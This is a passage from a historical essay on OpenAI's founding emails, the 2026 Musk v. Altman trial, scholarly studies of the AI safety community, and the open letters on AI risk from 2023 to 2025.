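They had privately conceded much of the essay's point within a month of the launch, but they did not keep this entirely to themselves. In March Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed telling a fact-checker at *Wired* that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

### A billion dollars promised, 38 million given

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments when it launched in December 2015. Brockman had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk wrote on 22 November that this would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said that the larger commitment was real and that he would cover whatever other donors did not.

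Musk eventually gave about $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is less than 4% of the announced sum and not much more than the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2017. An index of trial documents at The Tech Emails Files shows that in February 2016 Altman had asked him for $20 million a year for three years. Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI research at Tesla, estimated DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at around $250 million, so Musk's $38 million would have covered about eight weeks of them.

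It was also nearly four times the $10 million he had promised for safety research. Musk may not have seen these as separate causes, since he could regard a careful laboratory as a safety measure, and OpenAI did employ safety researchers. But once he could pay engineers to build AI before Google did, he spent most of his money on them rather than on academics studying the danger.

### The quarrel over control in 2017

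Musk's private messages from this period suggest that he was frightened, though mostly of a competitor. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier, he had estimated a greater than 10% chance that DeepMind would create what he called a "deep mind" within two or three years, and had urged his colleagues to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months.

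By July 2017 Sutskever thought that in as little as four years there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after running an experiment overnight. Getting there would take far more computing power than a charity could easily afford. After a meeting that month, Brockman reported that Musk had said the non-profit structure was right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed.

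They then negotiated over who would run a for-profit company. Brockman understood that Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that his influence would quickly fall to about 25% as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. He thought 16 members might suit a board that "ends up deciding the fate of the world".

On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiations, they said, had shown them how much control mattered to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent "an AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and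 whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Sutskever and Brockman seem to have believed what they wrote, although co-founders often fight over control and a noble reason is useful in any negotiation. They were risking the support of their main donor, and they offered to give up their own equity and personal control if that would keep him. They even admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had stopped them from raising the matter sooner.

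Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either start something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would not fund OpenAI further until they committed to stay. Altman said the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Eighteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit company that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the non-profit.

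In early 2018 Karpathy suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", and Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that this was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". That December, after leaving the board, Musk said that unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." He added that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis.

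### Which fears appear in the emails

The table sorts the main reasons that the founders gave one another. Some messages contain more than one.

| Date | Writer | Reason given | Kind of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Someone other than Google should build AI first | Rivalry with Google |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman | A distributed future seems safest, and safety is a requirement | Concentration of control, perhaps misalignment |
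| 22 November 2015 | Musk | A small budget would look hopeless beside Google's | Rivalry with Google, money |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever | Openness could help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI | Misalignment, misuse |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind wants one mind to rule the world | Concentration of control, rivalry with Google |
| 20 September 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Nobody should be able to become an AGI dictator | Concentration of control, with money as an admitted influence |
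| 1 February 2018 | Musk | Only Tesla could pay for a counterweight to Google | Rivalry with Google, money |

Rivalry with Google appears in four of the seven messages and concentration of control in three. Only Sutskever's message of January 2016 is clearly about the danger Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky had written about, that a machine might be unsafe whatever its owner wanted. "Money" covers both the capital needed to compete and the founders' hopes of getting rich.

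A desire to beat Google could come from fear that it was careless, fear that it was too powerful, or simply a love of winning. Musk may well have had all three motives.

The emails are a skewed sample, however. Most became public through Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, and OpenAI published others in 2024 to defend itself. Both sides were looking for messages about structure, money and control, and had little reason to search for long discussions of misaligned goals, which would not have helped their case. The shortage of such discussions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

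Much of the discussion took place outside email. The founders were constantly arranging phone calls and visits, and when Altman mentioned fundraising and hardware to Musk in December 2018, he said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". Lawyers blacked out some passages in the emails, and copies differ. Hassabis's name is missing from one published version of Musk's message about humanity's future but appears in another.

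Each side in the lawsuit published messages that embarrassed the other, so the combined collection is less flattering to everyone than either side's selection would have been. No comparable collection exists for DeepMind, whose founders never sued one another. This may be partly why they look less preoccupied with power than OpenAI's founders.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On his first day as a witness, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also said he had met President Obama in 2015 just to warn him about AI.

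Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and once a close friend. In his account, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying this insult was the reason OpenAI exists. He added that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever from Google.

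The quarrel links the fear of misalignment with the rivalry, because if Page really did not mind whether people survived, keeping AGI away from Google was a safety measure. Musk had told the story many times before the trial, so he did not invent it for the jury. But it is his version of a private conversation, and by 2026 he had a large financial interest in it.

The date of the argument is also uncertain. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013, while other accounts place it later. If it happened after May 2015, it can't have prompted Altman's first email, though it may have strengthened Musk's commitment. Even if the argument came first, it was Altman who proposed a new laboratory to Musk, and the reasons he gave in his email did not include Page's opinions.

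OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's sincerity. They argued that he had known about plans for a for-profit arm in the early years, and one of them, William Savitt, called his change of position "a tale of two Elons", according to Courthouse News. Musk acknowledged that xAI, the AI company he started in 2023, was itself a for-profit business. He also tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). These points damage his claim to be a guardian of the original mission, but they don't show that his fear of AI was insincere, because he could have feared it and also wanted to own it.

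On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and the jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

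The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The case gives historians sworn testimony and many documents, but no court judgement about who had been sincere.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

Altman's email of May 2015 contains, in two sentences, an argument that several founders of AI companies have relied on. Someone will build AGI whatever we do, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Someone who believes this can fear AI and build it without being a hypocrite. But the conclusion needs several further premises, most of which Altman left unstated:

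1. Nobody can stop AGI or delay it for long enough to matter.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large and lasting influence on what happens next.
3. The newcomers will be more careful than the people they hope to beat.
4. They will remain careful once they need billions of dollars and have competitors close behind.
5. By joining in, they will not make everyone else hurry.

Critics usually deny the fifth premise, arguing that a new competitor starts or worsens a race. In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe has a 20% chance if the existing leader builds AGI and a 10% chance if the careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has an even chance of building it first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But if the race makes both laboratories skip tests, and this adds eight percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total becomes 23%, which is higher than if the newcomer had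 stayed out, even though it is more careful.

The less likely the newcomer is to win, the less risk it can add before it does more harm than good. With a 10% chance of getting there first, it lowers the risk by only one point, so even a small increase from the race would outweigh the benefit. By December 2018 Musk thought OpenAI had no chance without a dramatic change. On that estimate, any pressure it put on Google added risk with no benefit to offset it. He was wrong about OpenAI's prospects, but the money that rescued it came from investors, which made the fourth premise harder to defend.

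The emails contain some evidence that OpenAI and DeepMind were in a race from the beginning. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to everyone he had recruited. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 a year. Higher pay alone does not make anyone careless, but Musk also demanded a significant result within nine months, which shows that he wanted OpenAI to hurry.

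Hassabis had hoped to avoid this by gathering the best AI developers in one team, which would have less reason to rush. But this would also leave AGI in the hands of one organisation, which Musk and Altman said they wanted to prevent. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI could therefore agree that AGI was dangerous and still disagree about what to do about it.

OpenAI's founders also foresaw that a race could make it hard to put safety first. Their March 2019 announcement of the for-profit company said that they would merge with an organisation that shared their values to avoid such a race, even if investors got nothing. But later founders kept applying Altman's argument to their own companies. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described two men who agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were competing to build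 it for that reason. Each rival can easily believe that it is more careful than the others, but they cannot all be right. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) concluded that the founding principles of OpenAI and Anthropic were giving way to an "arms race for market share".

It is harder to show that OpenAI caused the race. Google and Facebook were spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed, and advances in deep learning would have attracted other companies. OpenAI may have brought the competition forward by some years, or mainly changed who took part in it.

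In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and that this and the later departure of Anthropic's founders had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). This is an unusual admission from a founder, and it counts against the plan he had agreed to in 2015. The admission is also convenient for him, because he went on to say that all roads seem to lead to acceleration, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club".

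Musk's preferred remedy had also changed. In 2014 he had leaned towards regulatory oversight. He now wanted rival laboratories, including his own, to inspect each other's models before release, with governments stepping in only if a company ignored a problem, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

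## Studies of the AI safety community: shared reasoning, small network or self-interest

OpenAI's founders are unusually easy to study because a lawsuit made their emails public. To learn how the many less famous people came to fear superintelligence, historians have to rely on scholars who read the AI safety community's forums, interviewed its members or tracked who wrote papers with whom. Most of this work dates from after 2020. Those who have tried to explain the fear mostly give one of three accounts: good arguments persuaded able people, a small and well-funded network spread its worldview, or companies gained from talk of their products' vast power.

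### One community in many workplaces

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday*. They examined how people concerned about AI develop and pass on their ideas through web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that effective altruists, students of existential risk and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the distant future) had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

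Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imaginary member of the community, a student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on a forum. Such members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community can influence all three.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study by Ahmed and her colleagues as an ethnography and highlights its observations of close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. Much of this would also describe particle physics. They chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can show how the AI safety community holds together but not whether it is unusually closed.

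Studies of the AI safety community began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), on the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to know how outsiders got involved. Some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from a term's teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Other people told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. An observer who counted grants or conference attendance would mistake both groups for believers. Ahmed had already noticed a tight cluster of such people outside the mainstream when she was a graduate student at Berkeley, but this is a recollection, not part of the study.

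### What effective altruists told interviewers

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025, in *Economy and Society*) has better evidence for the 2010s. It compares effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. Its material on AI includes 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (the movement to transform human beings through technology) in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, plus 15 interviews on AI safety added for the article. Such interviews show which reasons people gave, but not how common each reason was.

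One graduate student in computer science at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He later changed his mind because of an argument from population ethics, not one about how machines behave. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with how much possible future people matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing today's eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. If a trillion future people count as well, the same chance amounts to about a billion lives. The student could therefore have changed his career while still thinking disaster unlikely.

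A computer science professor had decided not to work on AI safety, which he considered "fringe". He said that if he did, he would lose funding and could not support as many students, so he, at least, had a financial reason to avoid the subject.

The interviewees also described disagreement inside effective altruism. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the leaders' shift towards existential risk had left them out of touch with other members. A fellow of Bostrom's institute hoped the new priority was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the movement's priorities changed through struggles between conflicting expectations. Such disagreement makes it hard to believe that everyone in the network simply absorbed one worldview, although the leaders decided where most of the money went.

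### How far AI safety and AI ethics stay apart

In 2016 Crawford complained that fear of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Two years later, researchers on such harms had two conferences of their own, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety researchers never had a peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to their subject, and they published much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world they escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

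The largest attempt to measure the separation is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author "safety", "ethics" or "mixed" by the keywords in their papers. After leaving out authors with only one paper, they had a network of 4,564 people, with a link between any two who had written a paper together.

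Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people with the same label. It came to 83.1%, but whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. If ten authors were split evenly between two fields, 20 of the 45 possible pairs would be within a field, so random pairing would give a homophily of about 44%, and 80% would be high. If nine of the ten worked on safety, 36 of the 45 pairs would be within a field, and random pairing alone would give 80%. Roytburg and Miller therefore shuffled the labels among the authors many times and recalculated homophily each time. The real figure was clearly higher than chance.

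The 83.1% nevertheless leaves something out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. These three percentages fit together only if there are two categories:

- Of every 100 collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5 are within safety and 26.5 are with ethics authors.
- Those 26.5 make up 31.8% of the ethics authors' collaborations, so another 56.8 are within ethics.
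- That makes 130.3 out of 156.8 within a field, or 83.1%.

The calculation has no category for mixed authors, who work on both subjects and make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side.

Their other measures show a smaller gap. One counts the co-author links needed to get from one person to another. Five links or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

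Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. They take this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure is still 52.9% when the field labels are shuffled among authors. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would appear however the network was divided.

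The division is real, but Roytburg and Miller's word for it, "schism", seems too strong. Their safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so it is not quite a division between people who fear superintelligence and everyone else. They also left out everything before 2020, so they can't show when the fields separated.

The two fields overlap more in subject than in authorship. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, many from 35 laboratories and other organisations. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that had already occurred, while safety researchers wrote more about risks they expected from more capable AI. Both wrote about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

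Part of the quarrel is over what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project meant to reduce harm from AI, such as research on bias. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were something else.

### The case that good arguments persuaded people

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone describe the history as speculation growing into an academic discipline. In their account, Good and Vinge had ideas but no formal framework, Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned more rigorously using decision theory, and *Superintelligence* and deep learning then attracted researchers and money.

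The dates mostly support them. Bostrom published an essay on existential risks in 2002. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, James Martin, who had made his money writing and advising on computing, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of this paid for Bostrom's institute. According to the institute's own lore, the university seated Martin near Bostrom at a dinner and Martin was "blown away". The details are hazy, but if the story is roughly right, the academic persuaded the donor.

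But even though the argument is older than the money, the money may explain why it found an audience. Wiener and Good published in the 1960s, and few people took notice. The people best placed to judge the argument were also slow to agree. A deep-learning researcher recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that colleagues dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had replaced. They were judging Russell's speciality, so their dismissal is weak evidence that his argument was bad, but it does show that a good argument from a famous professor was not enough to persuade them.

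Researchers who accepted the conclusion have since disputed several of its premises. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than one general agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the fact that most possible designs would seek power means that the design people choose will do so. He pointed out that most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but engineers do not choose among them at random.

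Burden and his co-authors think the case holds despite these objections and no longer depends on a sudden leap in capability. The conclusion may therefore have several independent supports. A sceptic could reply that people already attached to the conclusion looked for new premises when the old ones weakened. One test would be whether they became less confident each time a premise weakened.

### The case that a network spread a worldview

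Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and the philosopher Émile Torres give the most sweeping version of this explanation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway technological change
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through space
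- rationalism, the movement around Yudkowsky's writings
- effective altruism
- longtermism

They argue that the wish to build AGI came out of these movements, which inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also argues that builders of AGI use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the link to eugenics, so the thesis is still current among critics.

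Torres, who belonged to these circles for ten years, told Hendrix that profit was at most half the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres said that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all come directly out of the movement, although many of their employees reject its ideas or have never heard of them. DeepMind fits this account well, since Legg's interest began with Kurzweil's book and Hassabis looked for his first investor at the Singularity Summit.

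However, the TESCREAL label covers people who disagreed about whether to fear superintelligence. Kurzweil was optimistic, Thiel worried about delay, and Yudkowsky worried about extinction. Membership can explain why all three took superintelligence seriously, but not why only some of them were afraid. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all.

The strongest reply to Gebru and Torres is that even if they are right about every historical link, advanced AI could still be dangerous. The shared origin of these fears matters more when someone counts the views of Tallinn, Musk and Altman as three separate judgements.

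The network explanation was also tested by chance in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and his grant fund dissolved. If money was holding the community together, the community should have shrunk. Ahmed had wondered at the time whether it would disappear within a year, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever. This doesn't settle the question, because Open Philanthropy was still funding the community and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy.

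People inside the network could suffer for dissenting. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the methods of existential risk research in 2021, they reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors, and arguing with others about whether funders would drop them. The professor who avoided AI safety also feared for his funding. Both sides could therefore punish people for the wrong opinion, so an outsider can't assume that public agreement on either side was entirely voluntary.

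### The case that companies gained from fear

Warnings that AI could destroy humanity also imply that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) says that the industry habitually overpromises and that "corporate-leaning institutes" studying AI's hazards help it do so. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call the alarm of figures such as Musk and Altman "strategic opportunism" that brings them attention, political power and venture capital.

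Neither work offers much direct evidence of motive. Grba's is a critical overview. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, but the remark about opportunism comes from their introduction. Reviewing academics' papers can reveal a weak argument without explaining why an entrepreneur repeated it.

In the 2010s the companies with the most AI to sell often played down the danger. Zuckerberg at Facebook and Ng at Baidu dismissed it, and Legg went quiet after Google bought DeepMind. Yudkowsky, who warned of it, had no product to sell. This makes it less likely that the fear was a form of marketing.

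Fear of superintelligent AI was useful for raising money and recruiting. When Sam Altman asked Elon Musk to back a laboratory, he raised the prospect of Google building AGI first. Altman publicly called for regulation before he had an AI company to protect, but an established company can want rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

Personal sacrifice is a better guide to sincerity. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger of AI, which is hard to explain as salesmanship, though leaving was easier at 75, after a celebrated career, than it would have been for a junior engineer. People who warned about AI and then went on building it made no such sacrifice, but this does not prove them insincere, because their fear and their hope of profit can both come from expecting AI to be enormously powerful.

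### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true, and different ones may fit different people. They do make different predictions about who should worry.

| Explanation | Who should worry most | Awkward case from the 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments | People who have studied the arguments, whoever their friends are | LeCun, who debated Russell and was unmoved |
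| A network | People with friends or funders in the community, whatever they have read | Hanson, an associate of Bostrom's institute who disputed the explosion |
| Company profit | People who sell AI | Zuckerberg, who dismissed the danger |

A single counterexample refutes none of these explanations, because each is a claim about tendencies. A proper test would need a comparison. Suppose 200 students read *Superintelligence*, with half randomly assigned to read it alone and the other half to read it in a club run by effective altruists. If 30 students in each half end up worried, the club made no difference. If 10 of the solitary readers and 40 of the club members end up worried, the club had a large effect. The assignment has to be random because students who are already worried are more likely to join the club.

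None of these studies made such a comparison, and nobody can now run one on the readers of 2014. The best substitute is a dated record of what someone believed before meeting the community and why they changed their mind. Karnofsky left one, but few others did. For less prominent people, the interviews that Taillandier began in 2016 come closest, but most of her interviewees had already joined these circles. AI researchers who read Bostrom in 2014 and found him unconvincing were unlikely to be among them.

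## Later campaigns: who signed and who did not, 2023 to 2026

AI researchers who read Bostrom in 2014 and were unmoved usually left no record of their reaction. Refusals became easier to see after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because campaigners kept asking famous people to sign warnings and reporters noticed who had not signed.

Campaigners published three short texts between March 2023 and October 2025, each with a different request. Comparing them with the open letter of January 2015, whose signatories asked only for research, gives a rough test of what the alliance of the 2010s could agree on. The names in the table are examples.

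| Text | Request | Academic signatories | Company signatories | Heads of leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Selman, Bostrom | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, LeCun | Yes |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Bengio, Russell, Selman, Tegmark, Price | Musk, Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, three DeepMind researchers | None from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
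| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Sutskever, Legg | Yes, except Meta's |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wilczek | Wozniak, Richard Branson of Virgin | None among the names announced |

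### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not agree quickly. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

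The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" combined worries that people in AI ethics and AI safety usually raised separately. It raised questions about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and it cited both Bostrom and a critique of language models that Gebru had co-written. It also opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

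At least 13 people in the San Juan group photograph are among the letter's prominent signatories. Selman is the most surprising, since he said in 2015 that superintelligence was not a big worry. He may have changed his mind, but the letter also gave several reasons to sign that were unrelated to superintelligence.

Some of the early signatures were false. Kelly's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* quotes LeCun, whose name had appeared on the list, as saying "Nope. I did not sign this letter." He added that he disagreed with its premise. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* reports that an early count of 1,125 names included three DeepMind researchers and a Google developer but nobody from OpenAI. The total later passed 31,000, which shows how far the letter spread but is weak evidence of expert opinion.

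Silicon Valley did not heed the call, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) put it.

### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, on 30 May, many people who had not signed the pause letter signed the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like work against pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so the names are more reliable than the early signatures on the pause letter. No leader of Meta signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face.

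Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, remarked that the new single-sentence letter was hardly more nuanced, but dropped the pause. He suspected that company heads liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without restricting them. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained its brevity more kindly, saying that people "might object to small details" in anything longer. Both explanations could be right, because everyone has fewer reasons to refuse a short text.

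The 2015 letter had avoided the word "extinction", whereas anyone who signed the May 2023 statement had to accept it. A signature on the statement is therefore much better evidence that someone took the danger seriously. But the statement gives no probability, date or cause, so people worried about misalignment could sign it, and so could people worried that terrorists will use AI to design a virus. It also contains no demands on companies building the technology.

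Musk and Wozniak were not on the list when Meyer wrote, although both had signed the more demanding letter in March. The linguist Emily Bender, who had co-written the critique with Gebru, objected to the whole approach. She wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

### The proposed prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably.

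*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) named the most prominent supporters, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who co-wrote the 2014 newspaper article. Most of the other famous supporters had no connection with the 2010s alliance. They included Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry; and two evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

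Supporters did not quite agree on what they were asking for. Russell said it was only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The blog post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* placed the request between the two 2023 texts, because it went beyond naming a priority but let companies keep building ordinary AI.

The same post describes an objection from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who argued that a real prohibition would need a global organisation with enormous power, which might be more dangerous than the technology. He also argued that research could hardly continue if nobody was allowed to build anything until it was proven safe. Tegmark answered that reformers had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison supports agreeing on a goal before working out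 the details, but it does not answer Ball's worry about enforcement, because one country can ban child labour without its rivals' cooperation.

The institute also published a poll, and Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Someone could want regulation and still want American companies to develop superintelligence first, so the better figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

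### Did the alliance break over limits?

One hypothesis that fits the four texts well is that academics and company leaders could agree on broad aims but not on limits. Heads of leading AI companies signed the two texts that set no limits but not the two that did, while Bengio and Russell signed all four.

Four texts are a small sample, however, and the exceptions suggest that what a signatory stood to lose mattered more than whether the text contained a limit. Mostaque signed the pause letter while running an AI company, but Stability AI was best known for generating images and was not close to surpassing GPT-4. Musk was only starting xAI and also had little to lose from a six-month pause by the leading companies. Hinton signed all but the pause letter, and he later explained that he had not wanted to criticise companies publicly while he worked for Google. He also considered a pause unrealistic,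 so his job may not have been the only reason.

Company leaders had a respectable reason to refuse a limit that applied only to them. If a laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses alone for six months, it ends up three months behind, but it keeps its lead if everyone pauses. The pause letter called for everyone to pause, with governments stepping in if necessary, so this cannot have been the whole objection.

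Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave another reason three years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He thought the models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a serious argument, though it was easier to make in 2026, when he himself wanted to slow down. It also implies that he disagreed with the pause letter's signatories partly about when limits should begin.

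This explanation fits the 2025 statement less well. That statement would have stopped only work on superintelligence, which several companies had publicly adopted as a goal. Leaders who had signed the extinction statement could still refuse to sign this one on Ball's grounds, or because they feared China would ignore a prohibition.

### Where the people from San Juan went

Many of the people named in the caption of the 2015 group photograph, which the Future of Life Institute published with the conference programme, had prominent roles in AI over the next decade. The table tracks nine of them.

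| Person | Later work |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2023 |
| Shane Legg | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind in 2023 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Inflection AI, then head of Microsoft's consumer AI division from 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, then co-founder of Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Research scientist at DeepMind |
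| Paul Christiano | Safety researcher at OpenAI, founder of the Alignment Research Center, then head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from 2024 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Professor at Berkeley and co-founder of Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI models |
| Owain Evans | Head of Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley |
| Jaan Tallinn | Lead investor in Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021 |

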